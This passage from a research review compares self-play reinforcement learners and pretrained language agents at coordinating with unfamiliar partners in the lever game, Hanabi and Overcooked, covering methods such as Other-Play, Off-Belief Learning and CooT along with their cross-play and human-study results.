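# Playing with strangers: pretrained language agents and self-play reinforcement learners with unfamiliar co-players

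## Self-play, conventions and the test with unfamiliar partners

Multi-agent artificial intelligence studies programs that act alongside other programs or people. One problem in the field is how to build an agent that can do a shared task well with a partner it has never met. People do this all the time. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), give the example of a pick-up football match, which a good player can join in a foreign country without speaking the language. Programs that learn a cooperative game by playing with copies of themselves usually play badly with unfamiliar partners, even when they score almost perfectly with those copies. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may already know enough about how people behave to fit in with a stranger, with no training on the game at all.

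Both kinds of agent need a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far in a game. A self-play learner builds its policy from scratch. It starts by acting more or less at random, controls every player, and keeps adjusting the weights of its neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. This takes a great deal of play. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained learners on the card game Hanabi for 20 billion steps. They estimated that this took 100 years of processor time for a population of 30, though they said this was probably an overestimate.

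A language agent has a policy as soon as somebody describes the game to it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) formalises a set-up in which a pretrained language model receives the rules, its role and the history of play as text, and returns an action without any change to its weights. In a second design, the model reads only the rules and writes a program that plays every seat. The prompts, memory and code that turn the model into a player are called the scaffold. The wording of the description matters for a language agent but not for an ordinary reinforcement learner, which receives only numbers. For example, if the text mentions a big red arrow, two language agents may both head for it.

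### Self-play and cross-play scores

Write J(a, b) for the average return, the total reward per game, when agent a plays as player 1 and agent b as player 2. The self-play score of agent i is then J(i, i), the return of a team made of copies of one agent or of agents that trained together. For two agents i and j that different people developed, or that at least trained separately, the cross-play score is

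XP(i, j) = ½ [ J(i, j) + J(j, i) ].

Results are averaged over both seatings because the seats can differ. One cook may stand next to the stove and the other next to the plates, and an agent may do well in one seat but very badly in the other.

Researchers score every pairing of several agents in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores elsewhere. The self-play–cross-play gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a small gap means agents do about as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves, while a large gap means they rely on arbitrary habits from training.

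The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mislead, though, because an agent that never scores a point with anybody has a gap of zero. Wolski and colleagues therefore trained 22 versions of one algorithm and discarded the 11 whose self-play scores were too low before comparing the rest. The cross-play score alone isn't enough either, since a low score could come from two weak players or from two strong players who misread each other.

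Most studies of reinforcement learners create unfamiliar partners by running the same code several times with different random seeds and pairing the resulting agents, on the assumption that separate runs resemble the work of separate developers. Wolski and colleagues tested this assumption on Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Agents from the same implementation but different seeds scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85, a difference well within the error. This supports the assumption, but only for one game and one training algorithm. Pairing agents trained with different algorithms, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play, is a harder test, and human partners are less familiar still.

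The distinction between self-play and cross-play also applies to language agents. Two copies of one model with the same prompt share all their tendencies, so Hayler and colleagues count such a pair as self-play. Their cross-play test pairs different models. A study that pairs a model only with itself doesn't test it with an unfamiliar partner, even if the model has had little training on the game.

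### Conventions and the lever game

The gap comes mostly from conventions. David Lewis gave the standard philosophical account in 1969. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises a convention in his sense as an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these regularities are not conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, which is a convention because driving on the left would have worked equally well. For agents in a game, a convention is an arbitrary agreement on what an action means or who does what, and it works only if both sides hold it.

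Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a driving example. Robots that learn by self-play to avoid collisions settle on swerving left or right, more or less at random. Robots from the same training run always avoid each other, but robots from separate runs crash in half of their encounters.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly richer example. Two players each pull one of ten levers, without talking. They receive the lever's reward if they both pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes one 1-point lever from another.

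Let r_k be the reward of lever k, and let p_k and q_k be the probabilities that the first and second players pull it. Their expected reward is the sum over all levers of r_k × p_k × q_k. For the first player, lever k is therefore worth r_k × q_k, its reward times the chance that the partner also pulls it. At the start of self-play, all the probabilities are near one tenth, so each 1-point lever is worth about 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever about 0.09. If the second player happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the others, lever 4 becomes the first player's best choice, and learning raises p_4. This makes lever 4 more valuable to the second player, so q_4 rises too. The two increases reinforce each other until both players always pull lever 4 and collect the full point. A different random start could have led them to lever 7 instead.

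When players from two separate training runs are paired, each could have settled on any of the nine 1-point levers, so the chance that they chose the same one is 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9. The other eight pairings in nine earn nothing, which makes the expected reward 0.11. Players do far better with the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one with its reward and both can single it out without having met. The table gives the expected rewards for four ways of playing.

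| How each player chooses | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent of the same type | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the one 1-point lever it settled on in training | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| At random among the nine 1-point levers | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| At random among all ten levers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always the 0.9 lever | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Three of these policies have no gap, but two of them are useless. A learner maximising its self-play score has a reason to avoid the policy that works best with strangers, because that policy scores a tenth of a point less in training. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, ordinary self-play learners earned the full point in training but failed with learners from other runs. Learners that used Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, earned 0.9 in both conditions.

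Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it breaks down in the ten-lever game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain the difference by how unexpected moves affect the agent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent prepares for the strongest reply, and a weaker reply only helps it. In their small example, the agent plans for a reward of 3, the human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent counts on the human to help it reach a reward of 8, but the human does something else and both get 1, the lowest possible reward. This can happen even when both partners are skilled, as with two excellent drivers from countries with different rules of the road.

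### The first move and the moves after it

Researchers often use "generalizes to new partners" for two different abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. The first is a good prior, meaning sensible expectations about others before seeing them act. Only the prior matters in a single round of the lever game. The second is in-context adaptation, in which the agent changes its behaviour during play in response to what the partner does, without any change to the model's weights.

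Adapting to a partner helps when the game is repeated. Against a self-play learner that always pulls lever 7, an agent that copies its partner's last move loses at most the first round. But if two adaptive players each copy the other, they just swap levers. Treutlein and colleagues describe an older method in which players choose at random among the best actions until they happen to match. In the lever game, the pair misses eight rounds on average before it can settle on a full point per round. Pulling the 0.9 lever loses a tenth of a point every round, so the random search scores higher only in games of more than about 80 rounds. Under a better rule, each player flips a coin after a miss to decide whether to keep the same lever or switch to the partner's. They match whenever exactly one of them switches, which is half the time, and the rule overtakes the 0.9 lever after about 18 rounds.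 With either method, the pair forms its convention during play.

Two research problems correspond roughly to these abilities. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a separately developed partner without first practising together or agreeing on how to play the particular game. Hu and colleagues ask what general learning rule several firms should agree on if they are building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody can list in advance. The firms may share the rule but not the strategies it produces. In the pure form of the problem, each agent then plays a fixed policy and has no time to revise it, so success depends entirely on the prior.

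In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it did not choose or train with, and often adapts to them during play. In the test proposed by Stone and colleagues, an evaluator draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random, and puts the agent under test in its place. The evaluator does the same with a rival agent, repeats this over many teams and tasks, and compares the total scores. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that the newcomer cannot control its teammates' policies, and that the teammates may have their own side goals if these do not conflict with the common task.

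In the lever game, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination call for different choices. An ad hoc player who joins self-play learners should pull a 1-point lever at random, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, and will earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the right choice in zero-shot coordination, where the partner is also trying to coordinate with strangers, but it would earn nothing with self-play learners because they never pull it. A result with "unfamiliar partners" therefore means little unless the reader knows which partners were used and how their developers prepared them.

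Papers draw the boundary in different places. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player has the same reward. Treutlein and colleagues note that a good zero-shot policy may itself include forming a convention partway through a game. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) treats few-shot teamwork, where teams practice together before the test, as a separate problem. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to adapt to a partner by reading the record of their earlier games, without changing its weights. A language agent can in principle do the same when its prompt includes the history of play. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) presents its benchmark as a test of whether language models have learned ad hoc teamwork as a by-product of their general training.

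The most direct evidence of how good a prior human text supplies comes from Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026). *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out to everybody for reasons outside the payoffs. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 might both say 1, or both say 100. The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, under instructions to pick any answer, to guess what another participant would pick, or to coordinate. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice gives 1.

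When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This is weak evidence of coordination, because models that all favour the middle option, for example, will agree without trying to. When the instruction was to coordinate, people caught up. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones, where the models tended to choose central options and missed cultural cues. Longer reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' performance to the human level or above.

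So models get a usable prior from text, at least for questions like these, though it matches the human prior only in some cases. The scores measure agreement among models, so we can't tell from them whether a model would choose what a human partner chooses, as a mixed team needs it to.

### Two test games: Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the research uses two games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in games of four or five players, and on each turn gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player names a colour or rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one teammate's hand, which uses up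 one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card stays on its colour's stack if it is the next number; otherwise it is lost, and the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. Players draw a new card after playing or discarding. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the lives run out, or when each player has taken one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point per card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the official rules a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many studies, including Hu and colleagues', let it keep its points, so the same play can receive very different scores in different papers.

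Hints are too scarce to tell players everything about their cards. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29, for 25 cards that each have a colour and a rank. Good teams therefore read more into an action than it literally reveals. Some of this is inference, since a teammate is unlikely to use a hint token on a card that doesn't matter now. The rest can be convention. Bard and colleagues describe two learners they trained separately, one of which used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, while the other used different colours to indicate which card to play. A grounded policy avoids conflicting conventions by relying only on what an action reveals under the rules, but it is somewhat less efficient. Human players have their own conventions and have published long guides to them on the web. A language model's training data may well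 include these guides, so we can't assume the model is new to Hanabi just because it wasn't trained to play it.

Overcooked is a video game about cooking in a kitchen, and researchers use a simplified version built by Carroll and colleagues. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. On each step a cook moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with whatever it is facing. A standard game lasts 400 steps, and the aim is to serve as many soups as possible. The original five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in Coordination Ring they have to agree on how to get round a narrow loop. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook easier access to a different part of the job. Forced Coordination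 puts the cooks in separate areas, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit the efficient method is to pass onions across the central counter instead of carrying them around it.

Nothing is hidden in Overcooked, and each game includes many soups, so an agent can watch its partner and adjust. Conventions still form about who fetches the onions or which way to go around the loop. Researchers still use the five kitchens, now with a wider range of partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests its agents there with separately trained agents and with human proxies (models that imitate records of human play). In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 73 people also played a shortened 200-step game with each type of agent.

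## Reinforcement learners trained to meet strangers

Ordinary self-play doesn't reward a learner for working well with strangers, so self-play learners are a weak baseline for language agents on this task. Since 2020, researchers have developed several methods that prepare reinforcement learners for unfamiliar partners from the start. Two of them, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, keep arbitrary conventions from forming. Other methods train the learner with many different partners or in many versions of the game, and some of the newest learners are designed to infer during play what kind of partner they have.

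### Other-Play

Many conventions depend on a choice between options that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi, for example, the rules are the same for all five colours, so swapping red and blue in every card, hint and stack would not change the score. A relabelling like this is called a symmetry of the game. It renames states, observations and actions but doesn't change the rewards, the effects of each action or what each player can see. Hanabi has 120 colour symmetries, one for each way of ordering the five colours.

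Ordinary self-play searches for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π, φ(π)),

where φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. Suppose two copies of a learner drift into using a red hint for "discard your fourth card" and a blue hint for "play your first card". A relabelled copy may read the two hints the other way round, so the habit now loses points in training and the learner drops it. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers but leaves the 0.9 lever where it is, which is why Other-Play settles on that one.

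Other-Play works with any self-play algorithm and needs only a small change to the training program. At the start of each game, the program gives each player its own random permutation of the colours, so one may see red where the other sees green, and it translates their actions back into the real game. Hu and colleagues also proved that if one developer uses Other-Play, the partner's developer cannot do better with any other learning rule. The proof assumes that states and actions have no names or other labels the players could use to coordinate. A language agent gets a description full of such labels, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

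Other-Play has two main limits. The developer has to supply the list of symmetries, and the method removes only conventions that break one of them. Two players can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". One of the Other-Play agents in the original experiments learned this convention.

### Off-Belief Learning

A more general approach is to stop the learner from reading hidden meanings into its partner's past moves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, used two policies to do this. The first, π₀, is fixed and usually acts at random. The second, π₁, is the one in training. At every decision the learner interprets the game so far as if π₀ had made all the earlier moves, and then chooses the action that would be best if everyone followed π₁ from that point on. The value of a situation in which a player has seen h is

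V(h) is the average of V₁(τ) over all full histories τ that fit h, each weighted by its probability if π₀ had made the past moves.

Here τ includes what the player can't see, such as its own cards in Hanabi, and V₁(τ) is the team's expected return if everyone plays π₁ from τ onwards.

Suppose a partner points out a green card. The learner learns that the card is green, but nothing from the partner's decision to mention it, since a random player would have been just as likely to point out a useless green card. So no convention about the reason for a hint can form. The learner still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts from now on. The result is the best possible grounded policy.

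In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and take half a point. Self-play learners used the light as a code. For half of them the light meant cat and for the other half it meant dog, so pairs from separate runs earned 10 points in about half the cases and lost 10 in the rest. Off-Belief learners always removed the barrier and earned 5, both with copies of themselves and with one another. In an older method, Alice learns the best response to a random partner. She expected Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet, so she ended the game for 1 point.

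Hu and colleagues proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, provided the learner keeps a little randomness so that equally good actions get equal probability. Separate developers who start from the same π₀ should therefore reach the same policy. That policy isn't always good. In the lever game, both players would choose at random among the nine 1-point levers, because each has a slightly higher expected value with a random partner than the 0.9 lever. The proof also requires players to take turns. Developers can convert a game with simultaneous moves by ordering the moves and hiding each one until everyone has acted, but the order they choose may change the policy.

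Purely grounded play ignores some information, since a sensible partner is more likely to point out a useful card than a useless one. The method recovers this information in stages. The policy learned from a random π₀ is level 1. It then serves as π₀ for level 2, the level 2 policy serves as π₀ for level 3, and so on. Players at level 2 assume that earlier hints came from a level 1 player, who gives hints for a reason. This brings conventions back, but every developer should arrive at the same ones.

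Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate these averages exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a second network to predict a player's own hand from the game so far, assuming that π₀ had been playing. At each training step, the program draws a hand from these predictions, simulates the chosen action and the partner's reply as if the player held that hand, and uses the outcome as the learning target.

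### Hanabi scores and the test with other random seeds

The table gives two-player Hanabi results from the two original papers. SAD, the Simplified Action Decoder, was a leading self-play method at the time. In the versions marked "card prediction", the network also had to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Year | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
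|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (plain self-play) | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 2020 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 2021 | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 2021 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 2021 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
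| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Plain self-play agents lose nearly all their points with a separately trained partner. Card prediction alone helps more than Other-Play alone, probably because it pushes agents to act on what they know about their cards. Level 1 agents trained with Off-Belief Learning score almost 21 out of 25 without any conventions. By level 4, they match the best self-play agents' score in self-play and lose only about a third of a point with separately trained partners.

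The rows from 2020 and 2021 aren't strictly comparable. For each method in 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The 2021 rows come from five seeds of a single design. With Other-Play and no card prediction, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

This raises a doubt about most cross-play scores, which come from one codebase run with several seeds. Such agents may agree with one another partly because they share so many small technical choices. Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by varying many of those choices, including the network type, weight initialization, number of layers and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight seeds of each version, 176 agents in all. Agents from different versions scored about as well together as agents from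 the same version. The 95% confidence intervals for the average score were 4.61 to 5.17 within a version and 4.75 to 4.94 across versions, so the study could have missed a gap of about 0.3 points but not a large one.

This makes the earlier Other-Play scores somewhat more believable, since shared code is a less likely explanation for them. But the study tested only Other-Play in Yokai, not Off-Belief Learning or any method in Hanabi, where network design did matter. The versions also came from one team changing its own settings, so they may have been more alike than programs written by separate teams. Wolski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two training settings changed the cross-play scores of ordinary learners.

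A bigger problem is that high scores with other seeds often don't carry over to other kinds of partner. In the 2021 study by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents scored 21.77 with other seeds but only 8.55 with Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate human games from a board-game website. They scored 4.05 with Color Bot, which earned extra reward for colour hints early in its training, because Other-Play agents in Hanabi tend to signal with ranks. Off-Belief agents at level 4 scored 16.76 with Clone Bot and 21.78 with Color Bot. Among the unfamiliar agents, they did worse than Other-Play only with Rank Bot, which was itself an Other-Play agent.

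Games with people showed the same weakness. In the 2020 study, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. With agents that differed from it only in seed, the self-play bot had averaged 20.99, about a point below the Other-Play average of 22.07. With people, the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 and the self-play bot 9.15, even though teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had earned. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% of games with the self-play bot. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, and the Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. Testing an agent with other seeds can therefore show that it plays badly with strangers, but a good result doesn't guarantee that it will play well with people.

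### Training with a varied population

A developer can also let partners form conventions and train the learner to cope with a wide range of them. The best-known method of this kind in Overcooked is Fictitious Co-Play, which *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced. The developer first trains several self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. The program saves copies of each agent at earlier points in training, when it was less skilled, and then freezes all of them. Finally it trains a new agent to maximise

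J_pop(π) = the average, over all partners p in the pool, of J(π, p).

One method, in *OvercookedV2* (2025), trains an agent with 24 frozen partners, which are three saved copies of each of eight self-play agents. Freezing the partners matters because agents that all learn together tend to end up playing the same way.

Later methods try to make the pool more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes two of them. Maximum Entropy Population training adds a reward for variety across the population. CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another, so that each learns a different way of playing. An agent could achieve this by playing well with its own copy and sabotaging the game with anyone else, so the method includes a correction to prevent it.

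These methods don't always produce the variety they are meant to produce. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how much the agents in a pool differed in their choice of action in the same situation, where 0 means identical behavior. Averaged over the five original kitchens, the pools scored 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for Maximum Entropy Population training and 0.429 for CoMeDi. But in the Forced Coordination kitchen, the two most similar agents in the Maximum Entropy pool were practically the same partner, differing by only 0.005, compared with 0.112 for the closest pair under Fictitious Co-Play.

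Population training works less well when the learner can't tell what its partner is doing. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores. It would fail in the lever game too, since no self-play agent in the pool ever pulls the 0.9 lever. Overcooked suits it better because the learner can see where its partner is going. Even there, the resulting agent can usually play in only one kitchen, and each new kitchen requires a new pool of partners.

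### Training in many environments

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to self-play but changed the kitchen in every game. The learner has no partner except its own copy, and it maximises

J_env(π) = the average, over all environments m, of J_m(π, π),

where J_m is the return in environment m. An agent that trains in one kitchen can get by with a routine such as walking to the third square from the left and interacting. That routine is useless once the pots and onions move, so only more general habits survive.

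The first test of the idea used a small grid with two green squares. The players earn 3 points when they stand on different green squares and lose 1 point on every step. The cross-environment learner reached a normalised score of 0.931 with separately trained partners on a grid it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did fairly well with new partners on the grid it was trained on but failed when the green squares were in different places.

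For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they kept the five original kitchens out of it. They trained every method for 3 billion steps. The cross-environment agents, which trained on generated kitchens, still beat agents trained in the original ones when each played there with partners trained from other random seeds. On 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero every time, as did E3T, a self-play method that makes one player act partly at random and trains the network to predict what others will do. Training the cross-environment agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved it there but made it worse in new ones.

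These kitchens were only partly new to the cross-environment agents, because the generator took its walls from the five originals and varied mainly the position of the equipment. Jha and colleagues also recognised a problem with pairing agents trained with the same method from different seeds. If every seed learns to go clockwise, the agents will score well together even if they can't handle a partner who goes the other way. They therefore also paired agents from different methods, and the cross-environment agents again performed best.

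The results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played, 40 in each of two of the original kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But people rated it the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them less often than the other agents did. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people even when they were playing inefficiently, which would explain both the good ratings and the lower score.

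Variety in the environment isn't always enough to prevent conventions. The November 2026 follow-up, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Cross-environment agents coped with new goal positions, but their scores fell when they met a new partner. The researchers also found conventions in agents trained across many Overcooked kitchens. For example, from the same corner of Coordination Ring, some went clockwise and others anticlockwise.

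They therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained a pool of agents across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late copies of six of them, and trained a new agent with this pool across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only if it anticipated its partner's move. Removing this prediction task lowered cross-play scores.

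In the foraging game, the new agent scored about twice as much as the earlier cross-environment agent when both the partner and the goal positions were new. In the study with 73 people, it earned more in both kitchens than every other method tested. But the study didn't test E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent with people in 2025, so we don't know whether the new agent would beat E3T.

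The new agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot held one onion and the farther pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to bring the third. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to the farther pot and added its onion there, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

### Learners that adapt during play

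Some learners are built to adjust to a new partner during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains a network on records of many agents' games and sorts their behaviour into a small number of strategies. An agent then learns how best to respond to each strategy. When it plays with a stranger, it uses each strategy to predict the partner's next move and gives more weight to those that predict well. It keeps some weight on the others in case the partner changes approach partway through. In a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and a time limit on orders, this agent did better overall than earlier methods when paired with new agents, and it also worked well with people.

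*CooT* doesn't use a fixed list of strategies. It creates partners with hidden preferences, such as one that loses points for standing still or for picking up dishes, using a method from Hidden-Utility Self-Play, an earlier population method. It then trains a best response to each partner, and a transformer learns from 36 of these best responses. Given a current situation and the record of up to five games with a partner, the transformer predicts what the best response to that partner would do. The record is empty when the transformer meets a new partner. Each finished game goes into the record, replacing the oldest one once the record is full.

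The developers tested CooT across 50 games with each new partner, in four Overcooked kitchens and a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes. Its average return was 68.79, compared with 56.16 for an agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Most of the advantage came from kitchens where the cooks depend on each other. In the version with several recipes, CooT earned 45.96 and the next best method earned 30.21. CooT did not lead in the ordinary Coordination Ring or in Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can do much of the work alone.

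CooT's returns rose over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner. When the developers suddenly swapped in a partner with different preferences, CooT took between one and six games to recover, about as long as it takes for games with the new partner to fill a five-game record. In a study, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent. CooT averaged 63.5 and the next best agent 53.0, though the margins of error overlap. Half the participants picked CooT as the best partner.

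CooT had not played with its test partners before, but they came from the same process as its training partners and had the same kinds of hidden preference. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, ICRL4AHT, in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. In-context reinforcement learning means a trained network improves at a task by reading the record of its own attempts, with no change to its weights. They trained such networks on games with 80 teammates produced by reinforcement learning, then tested them with four families of teammates that followed hand-written rules. The game was OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only the five-by-five area around it, the recipe changes after each delivery, and a wrong dish lowers the score.

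They tested two main methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on records of another learner's progress from beginner to expert, in the hope that the transformer will make the same kind of progress during play. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based, learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, was trained on the same records, but directly to increase its return. The table gives the average returns, with an agent that acts at random for comparison.

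| Agent | New teammates, familiar kitchens | New teammates, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents did about as well as random actions in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. Their returns stayed flat over 100 games with the same teammate, so they weren't adapting. The random agent's score came almost entirely from its teammates. One of the four teammate families can cook on its own, and with a partner from this family, the random agent's team earned between 35 and 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens. The averages therefore make it hard to see how rarely any agent helped. In one wide kitchen, the two main methods had negative returns, while random actions neither earned nor lost points.

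Jing and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Showing the network its teammate's actions didn't produce adaptation, and neither did a larger network or a different kind of memory. Extending the record to 10,000 steps, about 100 games, helped a little in some kitchens but not in the hardest.

CooT's success is hard to reconcile with these failures because CooT uses nearly the same method as one of the agents that failed. One likely reason is the hand-written teammates, which chose a different action from the training teammates in more than half of all situations. But they can't be the only reason, because when Jing and colleagues used new teammates trained by reinforcement learning, the agents still barely improved from game to game, although returns in familiar kitchens were moderately better. The limited view may also matter, since an agent that can see only a small area often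 can't see what its partner is doing, while CooT played in kitchens where nothing was hidden.

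## Overcooked: language agents and trained learners with human-like partners

Overcooked allows a fairly direct comparison between language agents and trained learners, because several studies have tested them with the same human proxies. Carroll and colleagues made these proxies in 2019 from recordings of pairs of people playing online, using 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split each kitchen's recordings into two sets and trained a network on each to predict a person's next action. One network, the imitation agent, could serve as a training partner for other agents, and they kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. The networks sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

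### Self-play learners with human proxies and people

Self-play learners did far worse with the proxy than with their own copies. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists an average of 190.8 points for one of these learners paired with its copy in Coordination Ring. With the proxy, self-play learners struggled to match even the imitation agent, which earned 59 points in one seat and 70 in the other. Some loss was unavoidable because the proxy is not a strong player. But a learner trained with the proxy did much better, so the proxy's mistakes can't explain the whole drop.

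Carroll and colleagues also trained a learner with the imitation agent as its partner. In Coordination Ring this learner earned 126.4 and 129.8 points with the proxy. They then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. The learner trained with the imitation agent scored higher than the self-play learners in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games, mostly ones in which people had toyed with the agent instead of cooking, but not quite significant with those games included (p = 0.06).

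In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play learners used only the top pot, and stood waiting for the human to empty it while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, their play usually depended on everyone going the same way round, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People could learn these habits and work around them but the proxy could not, which probably explains why the self-play learners did less badly with people than with the proxy.

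### GPT-4-turbo with the same proxies

Agashe and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, with the proxies as partners and without training it on the game. Their scaffold has three parts. The memory holds the rules, a description of the kitchen, its current state and the agent's past actions. In the reasoning step, the model reads this, writes a short explanation and chooses an action from a list, such as picking up an onion from a particular dispenser. The grounding code then converts that action into individual moves.

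The code calculates how far each cook is from every pot, dispenser and shared counter, identifies which of these the partner is blocking, and removes impossible actions from the list. The model therefore never has to find a route, whereas the trained learners have to learn to navigate one square at a time. The prompt also states that the two players have agreed on certain conventions, although the proxy had not agreed to any.

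The table gives the returns with human proxies from the first and second seats. HSP stands for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which other researchers had tested in only three of these kitchens.

| Kitchen | Imitation agent | Learner trained with imitation agent | HSP | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 103.5 / 110.0 | 156.4 / 163.9 | – | 160 / 160 |
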